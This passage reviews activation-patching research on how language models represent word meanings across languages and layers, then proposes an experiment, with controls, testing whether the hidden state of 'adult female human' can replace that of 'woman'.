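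The experiment shows that many more features can recur than have the expected effect. But all of these features concern translation, so it does not show how many of the features shared by two words affect how the model uses their meaning. If "woman" and "adult female human" shared 22 features, researchers would still have to change those features, one at a time and together, to find out which ones affect the model's answers about the person described.

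## Moving a meaning from one prompt to another

Changing one feature at a time shows what that feature does, but not whether one expression's whole hidden state can replace another's. Activation patching can test this. Researchers have often used it with translations, and sometimes with descriptions of named people and things, but apparently never with a word and the phrase that defines it.

### How activation patching works

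A patching experiment uses two runs of the same model. Researchers save a hidden state from the run on a source prompt, *S*, and insert it into the run on a target prompt, *T*:

*hⱼ*(*T*, *i*) ← *hⱼ*(*S*, *k*).

Here *hⱼ*(*T*, *i*) is the state at position *i* of the target prompt after layer *j*, and *k* is a position in the source prompt. The later layers then compute from the inserted state. Nothing else in the target run differs, so any change in the output must come from that state.

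*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) lists "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" as other names for the method. The paper gives two preconditions. The model must answer both prompts correctly without a patch, and the two answers must differ. If they were the same, the output would not show whether the patch had worked.

The effect of a patch also depends on its position and layer. Attention carries information from a word's state to later positions, after which replacing that state makes little difference. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tested this with prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the". Replacing the state at "linguist" changed the answer in early layers, but in late layers the patch had to replace the state at the final token. A failed patch at a word's position in a late layer is therefore not evidence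 that the word's state lacks the meaning.

### The output language comes before the concept

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) copied internal states from one translation prompt to another in Llama 2 7B. Each prompt gave five words with their translations, then a new word, and ended with an opening quotation mark where the translation should go. For example, the source prompt might require the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the state at the final quotation mark, one layer at a time, for 200 such pairs.

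| Layer patched (of 0–31) | Output | Concept from | Language from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese | target prompt | target prompt |
| 12 to about 16 | "limone" (lemon in Italian) | target prompt | source prompt |
| From about 16 | "libro" (book in Italian) | source prompt | source prompt |

At layer 12, the state at the quotation mark already specifies Italian but not yet which word to translate. The remaining layers can still get the concept from the French word for "lemon", which is in the target prompt. By about layer 16, the state at the quotation mark also contains the concept, so the patch replaces both the language and the concept.

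The researchers also patched from prompts that paired random words in random languages, which made translation impossible. Patching at layers up to 11 did no harm, so the early state at the quotation mark probably only marks where the answer goes. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, the stage with the target concept in the source language was less pronounced, which suggests that language and concept appear at closer layers in those models.

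### Separate or entangled

The order in which they arrive does not show whether the concept is independent of language. Dumas and colleagues considered two hypotheses. On the first, a word's representation is the sum of a concept part and a language part:

*z*(*C*, *ℓ*) = *z*(*C*) + *z*(*ℓ*),

where *C* is the concept, *ℓ* is the language, and the two parts lie in directions at right angles to each other. The model can then turn *z*(*C*) into a word of any language, and needs one procedure for each output language. On the second hypothesis, concept and language are entangled. The model represents the German word for "book" only as a German word, and needs a separate procedure for each pair of languages. For ten languages, that makes 10 procedures on the first hypothesis and 90 on the second.

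To distinguish the hypotheses, the researchers moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated. They replaced its state at a chosen layer and all later layers, because the concept builds up at the quotation mark over several layers. With a German source word, the model now gave the Chinese word for "book" when the patch began at any layer from 0 to 15. Both hypotheses predict this result, since either way the patch replaces the word the model has to translate.

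The decisive step was to average the states of one concept from five prompts with different input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian). If the first hypothesis is right, the average is

(1/5) Σᵢ [*z*(*C*) + *z*(*ℓᵢ*)] = *z*(*C*) + (1/5) Σᵢ *z*(*ℓᵢ*).

If the model represents concept and language separately, averaging leaves the concept part unchanged and mixes only the language parts, so the model should still translate well. If it doesn't, the average blends five different representations and may not correspond to any concept, so translation should get worse.

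Averaging across languages gave the right Chinese word a higher probability than using a single source did. Averaging over five sets of example translations for one language pair did not help, so the gain came from combining languages. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote, in which the concept the languages share outweighs errors in any one of them. They found the same improvement in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. *RomanLens* (2025) later used the same design for translation into Hindi.

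The result supports the first hypothesis, with two caveats. First, Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the output language, so one of the averaged states came from the word the model had to produce. Second, averaging might not cause interference even if each language has its own directions for concepts. If the later layers read all these directions and add up the evidence, each language contributes a fifth of the evidence for "book", and the total is the same as from a single source. Translations have similar states in the middle layers, which makes such separate directions less likely, but the averaging test alone doesn't rule them out.

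### Where the improvement comes from

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the experiment without the overlap between source and output languages, at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model for European languages. The study used 398 nouns and averaged over dozens of language pairs (42 for a French-to-English target prompt), none of which included English or either language of the target prompt. For most target language pairs, the model translated a patched concept at least as accurately as the same concept without patching, even early in training.

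They also scored the whole word the model wrote. Dumas and colleagues had measured the probability of the first token of any accepted translation. That method can count a wrong word as correct if it begins with the same token as the right one, as "organ" and "organizer" may.

Körner and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that some of the gains did not reflect better translation. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without a patch, the model translated it as "avocado", and with the averaged state it gave the expected "attorney". Words in other languages rarely have both senses, so averaging keeps the sense they share. The model also copied French "tour" unchanged into English without a patch, but produced "tower" after patching. Removing ambiguity may therefore also explain part of the improvement in the original experiment.

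Ambiguity also affected the scoring. The dataset gave "wife" as the translation of "femme", so the model's answer "woman" counted as an error. Most other errors were also near misses, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor". Patching worked worse for rare words, some of which the model almost never produced correctly. That may matter for definition phrases, which are even rarer.

When the source and target prompts used the same pair of languages, patching was no better than ordinary translation and often worse, especially for languages with little training data. Körner and colleagues conclude that the patch does not completely overwrite the information from the original word.

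Both studies tested only simple material. Dumas and colleagues drew their concepts from a list of 200 picturable words. They acknowledge that more complex concepts might behave differently, as might concepts specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods). Körner and colleagues included nouns that are harder to picture, but no other parts of speech.

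### Writing a definition from a patched word

Dumas and colleagues also tested whether a model could define an averaged concept. The target prompt listed words with short descriptions, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and ended with a word still to be described. They replaced that word's state with another word's average state across several languages, then let the model continue.

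The model described the inserted concept. The researchers scored the descriptions by using an embedding model to compare them with dictionary definitions. By this measure, the descriptions were as good as those the model wrote when it saw the word itself, or slightly better. A word's state therefore contains enough information for the model to write a definition. This experiment is the reverse of the one by Cárdenas Piepereit, which copied the state after a description and tested whether the model produced the name.

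The researchers took the averaged states either "from translations" or "from definitions", and both worked about equally well. The label "from definitions" can be misleading, because those states came from the last token of the word to be defined, before its description began. For "ant", the model had read definitions of other words but not one of "ant". The result shows that a word has a similar representation in a translation prompt and in a definition prompt, but not that the text of a definition produces the same representation as the word.

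### Attention heads that carry whole words

Copying a whole hidden state moves everything in it, including the language, the task and the spelling. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht and colleagues copied only the outputs of attention heads that Llama-2-7b relies on to translate words or give synonyms. Finding these heads took a separate patching experiment.

Take the word "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The clean prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, followed by "w". In the corrupted prompt, other random tokens replace the first half, so "waxwing" no longer appears there. The researchers copied the output of one head, at the last token before the final "w", from the clean run to the corrupted one. They then measured how much this raised the probability of "ax" after "w":

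score(head) = mean over words of [*P*(second token | patched) − *P*(second token | unpatched)].

A head that copied only the next token would help the model produce "w", which is already in the prompt. If a head helps with "ax", it has probably copied more of the word. The researchers call the highest-scoring heads concept induction heads. They found token induction heads with a similar test that used random tokens and measured the probability of the next one. The two groups of heads overlapped little.

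Disabling the token heads had the opposite effect from disabling the concept heads. Llama-2-7b could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Only Pythia-6.9b, trained on far less text than the other three models, became worse at both kinds of task. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of head may not yet have separated in that model.

With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7b also began to paraphrase. Asked to copy a sentence, it changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a single line that does the same thing. This is probably because a model normally copies text both token by token and by meaning, so without the token heads it still receives the meaning but has to generate the wording again. These are individual examples, and the copying of meaning was imperfect,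 since Llama-2-7b also left out the phrase "not without pleasure" from its sentence.

Feucht and colleagues then patched the outputs of concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. When the Spanish word meant "child", the model wrote the Chinese word for "child". The effect was strongest when they patched about 80 of Llama-2-7b's 1,024 heads. Copying the full state at the same position had changed the language as well as the concept, so these heads seem to carry mainly the concept.

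Function vector heads can have the reverse effect. Their outputs indicate to a model which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. Patching these outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made Llama-2-7b answer in English without changing the concept.

This separation is incomplete. Patching function vector heads from the Spanish–Italian prompt into the Japanese–Chinese one did not switch the output to Italian. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept score also had the highest function vector score. Even so, the patching results are further evidence that a model can handle a word's meaning separately from its language. None of the experiments tested whether the concept heads carry the meaning of a definition phrase, whose meaning has to come from several words.

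### A layer map of multilingual generation

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) extended this work to whole sentences. They looked for texts that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, for example well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri. They then copied the state at the last token of the prompt from the successful run into the unsuccessful one, one layer at a time and only for the first step of generation.

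They compared four kinds of patch:

- **Matched:** the state from the successful translation of the same text
- **Shuffled:** the state from the successful translation of another text
- **Mean:** the average state over all successful translations
- **Mean difference:** the average successful state minus the average unsuccessful one, added to the existing state

Only the matched state contains information about the particular text. An effect that all four produce must come from something else.

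The first large effect was of this kind. In Gemma-3-4B, when the successful run translated into English, patching in matched states raised the output's score for overlap with a reference translation by 8.0 points at layer 15 and 28.5 at layer 16. Shuffled states raised it by almost the same amounts, 7.8 and 28.5 points, so the patch had switched the output to English without supplying the content. None of the sets of SAE features that the researchers tried reproduced the switch.

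Content had an effect one layer later, at layer 17. When both runs had the same output language, matched states improved the translation by 1.8 points at that layer, while shuffled states worsened it by 2.4 points. In a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17 with matched states, but stayed near 25% with shuffled ones. The order was the same in the other two models, although the changes were more gradual in Llama-3.1-8B.

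| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Choice between closely related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |

The last row covers pairs such as Swedish and Nynorsk (a written form of Norwegian) or Russian and Ukrainian. Even at those layers, patching rarely switched the output from one language to the other. In Gemma, it did so in at most 12% of cases.

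This order broadly agrees with the results for single words, where the output language also came before the concept. The early switch to Italian in Llama 2 need not conflict with an English default, because Qian and Scherrer found that other widely used languages in Latin script switched about as early as English.

However, what they call content may be quite narrow, since the patched state in the reading test might contain only the letter of the right answer. The state at the last token reflects the coming output as well as the input, as in the naming experiments, where patching a subspace changed which word the model produced. To test whether a phrase and a word have the same meaning inside the model, researchers should instead take the state at the end of the phrase, before the model has to answer anything.

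### From a description to a name

The closest existing experiment takes the state from that position. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied how models complete sentences such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To answer "Yoko Ono", a model would normally have to work out that John Lennon performed "Imagine". The researchers copied the state at the last token of "the performer of Imagine" into another prompt, in place of the letter "x" after a list of names with short descriptions. They checked whether the model continued with John Lennon's name.

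Depending on the model, this worked in 46 to 75% of cases where the model had answered the full question correctly. On average, it first worked at layer 8.9 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and at layer 27.1 of 80 in Llama 3 70B. The state at the end of a description can lead a model to name the person described, even in a different prompt.

The success criterion was generous, though. The researchers tried every combination of source and target layer and sampled three continuations for each, which gives a 32-layer model about 3,000 chances to produce the name. Some states may also have contained only an association between the song and the singer. The researchers excluded questions that the model could answer from "The spouse of Imagine is", but this doesn't show that "Imagine" alone would fail to produce "John Lennon". The task also differs from understanding a definition, because identifying a song's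 performer requires recalling a fact, whereas understanding "adult female human" requires combining the meanings of three words.

*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) used a stricter test in small transformers. It took the state a model formed for an entity described in one prompt and copied it into a question about a different relation. For example, if the state after "the performer of Imagine" represents John Lennon, it should lead to "Liverpool" when copied into a question about place of birth. This worked only after the models had learned to generalise beyond their training examples. The test helps answer the objection that a state might represent only one upcoming word, because the same state has to produce different answers to different questions.

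### A test for "woman" and "adult female human"

Researchers could combine these methods to test a definition phrase. The source prompt would be an unfinished sentence such as "The photograph shows an adult female human". They would take the state at "human", where the model is predicting how the sentence continues, not which word the phrase defines. Each of three target prompts would contain a few worked examples of the task followed by a one-token word, and the researchers would insert the state at that word.

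| Task | Word replaced | Normal answer | Answer expected for "woman" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into French | book | livre | femme |
| Name the counterpart of the other sex | uncle | aunt | man |
| Name the young of the same sex | bull | bullock | girl |

The researchers should choose examples for the last task carefully, since many animals have no common word for a young female. Before patching, they should check that the model gives the normal answers, and that it gives the expected ones when "woman" or "adult female human" appears as text in the target prompt. If the model can't do the task when the phrase is written in the prompt, a failed patch is uninformative.

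Copying from the phrase to the word is easier to interpret than the reverse, because the target prompt doesn't contain "adult" or "female" and the inserted state has to carry the whole meaning. If researchers instead inserted the state of "woman" at the end of a three-word phrase, later tokens could still attend to the first two words. Researchers would have to block that attention to make the test equally strict. Both directions are still worth trying, since *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* found consistent effects both ways after swapping states between two contexts of an ambiguous word.

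Researchers should vary the source and target layers independently. A model may need more layers to combine three words than to process a familiar one, and by then later positions may already have used the state at the target word. Biran and colleagues found that moving a state from a later layer back to an earlier one could correct up to 66% of wrong answers when they chose the best layers for each question. To avoid overstating success this way, researchers could choose the layers using half of the items and report results for the other half.

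Researchers should also use several target words for each task. *Patchscopes* (2024), which introduced decoding a state by inserting it into another prompt, found that traces of the replaced token could interfere. After a state for Paris Hilton replaced the one for "x", one model's output described "x" as a placeholder. An answer about books rather than women would suggest the same problem.

### Controls

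The phrase "adult female human" could produce "femme" even if the state at "human" contained only part of the meaning, so each control changes or removes something different.

| Source of the state | What it tests |
|---|---|
| "woman" in another sentence | The best result to expect from a patch |
| "adult human" | Whether "female" matters |
| "female human" | Whether "adult" matters |
| "human" | How much comes from the last word alone |
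| "adult male human" and "young female human" | Whether a similar phrase with another meaning does as well |
| "old wooden chair" | The effect of inserting any three-word phrase |
| A random vector of the same length | The effect of disrupting the state |

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) used the last kind of control, replacing successful patches with random vectors of equal length. The unrelated phrase serves the same purpose as the shuffled states in the layer map, which showed that a state without the right content can still greatly improve the output.

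For translation, two comparisons would show how much "female" and "adult" contribute. The log-ratio of the probabilities of "femme" and "homme" (man) depends mainly on sex, and that of "femme" and "fille" (girl) mainly on age. Here are some invented results:

| Source | log [*P*(femme) / *P*(homme)] | log [*P*(femme) / *P*(fille)] |
|---|---|---|
| "woman" | 6 | 5 |
| "adult female human" | 5 | 4 |
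| "adult human" | 0 | 3 |
| "female human" | 5 | 1 |
| "old wooden chair" | 0 | 0 |

Adding "female" to "adult human" raises the first log-ratio by 5, and adding "adult" to "female human" raises the second by 3. The state at "human" would therefore contain information from both earlier words. If the second log-ratio for "adult female human" had been 1 instead of 4, adding "adult" would have made no difference to it.

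"Female human" might score almost as high as the full definition because people usually assume that a human is an adult unless told otherwise. The comparison with "young female human" would then be more informative, because that phrase should favour "fille" if the model represents age.

### What each outcome would mean

If the definition did about as well as "woman" on all three tasks, and better than the incomplete and mismatched phrases, the state at "human" could replace the state at "woman" in those tasks. This would be much stronger evidence of a shared meaning than high cosine similarity or a large overlap of features. If the definition worked only for translation, the state at "human" might contain an association with "femme" but not the properties needed for the other tasks.

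The model might instead answer "humain" (human) no matter which words came before "human" in the source. This would suggest that the model doesn't combine the phrase at its last token and that later positions read the three words separately. Researchers could test this by copying the states of all three words into a three-token expression. If that worked, the model would have the information it needs to treat the phrase as "woman", but no single state that could replace the state of the word "woman".

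If the transfer works only when the source layer is later than the target layer, that would mean the model does form a suitable state for the definition, but too late to use it in the same way as the word's. If the transfer fails even for "woman" taken from another sentence, that would suggest a problem with the setup, and the result for the definition would be uninformative.

The word "human" could also interfere, because its state contains information about the word itself as well as any meaning built from the phrase. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) offers a possible way round this. It combines the weights of 80 concept induction heads into a single linear map that emphasises what those heads read from a state. Analogies such as "Athens − Greece + China = Beijing" worked up to 80% of the time with the transformed states, compared with 47%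 with the original ones. About 256 of the 4,096 dimensions were enough, so researchers could patch only those dimensions of the target word's state. But a failure would be harder to interpret, because the heads might not read meanings that come from several words.

Even a successful patch would not make the two expressions interchangeable for every purpose. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) swapped states between near-synonyms at the ends of lines of verse. When the state of "joy" was patched into "bliss", the model ended the next line with "toy", and when "pain" was patched into "grief", the line ended with "rain". So a word's state also affects the next rhyme. A patch from "adult female human" could produce the right translation and still lead to a rhyme with "human".

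One pair of expressions would not support a general conclusion. A wider test could include "adult female horse" for "mare", "adult male horse" for "stallion" and "young male human" for "boy", and use each phrase as a mismatched baseline for the others. It should also include less familiar wordings, such as "fully grown person of the female sex". "Adult female human" is rare in ordinary text but common as a definition of "woman", so a model may have learned it as a fixed expression. If only that wording worked, the model would probably be recognising a stored phrase, as it does with "Star Wars", rather than combining the meanings of its words.
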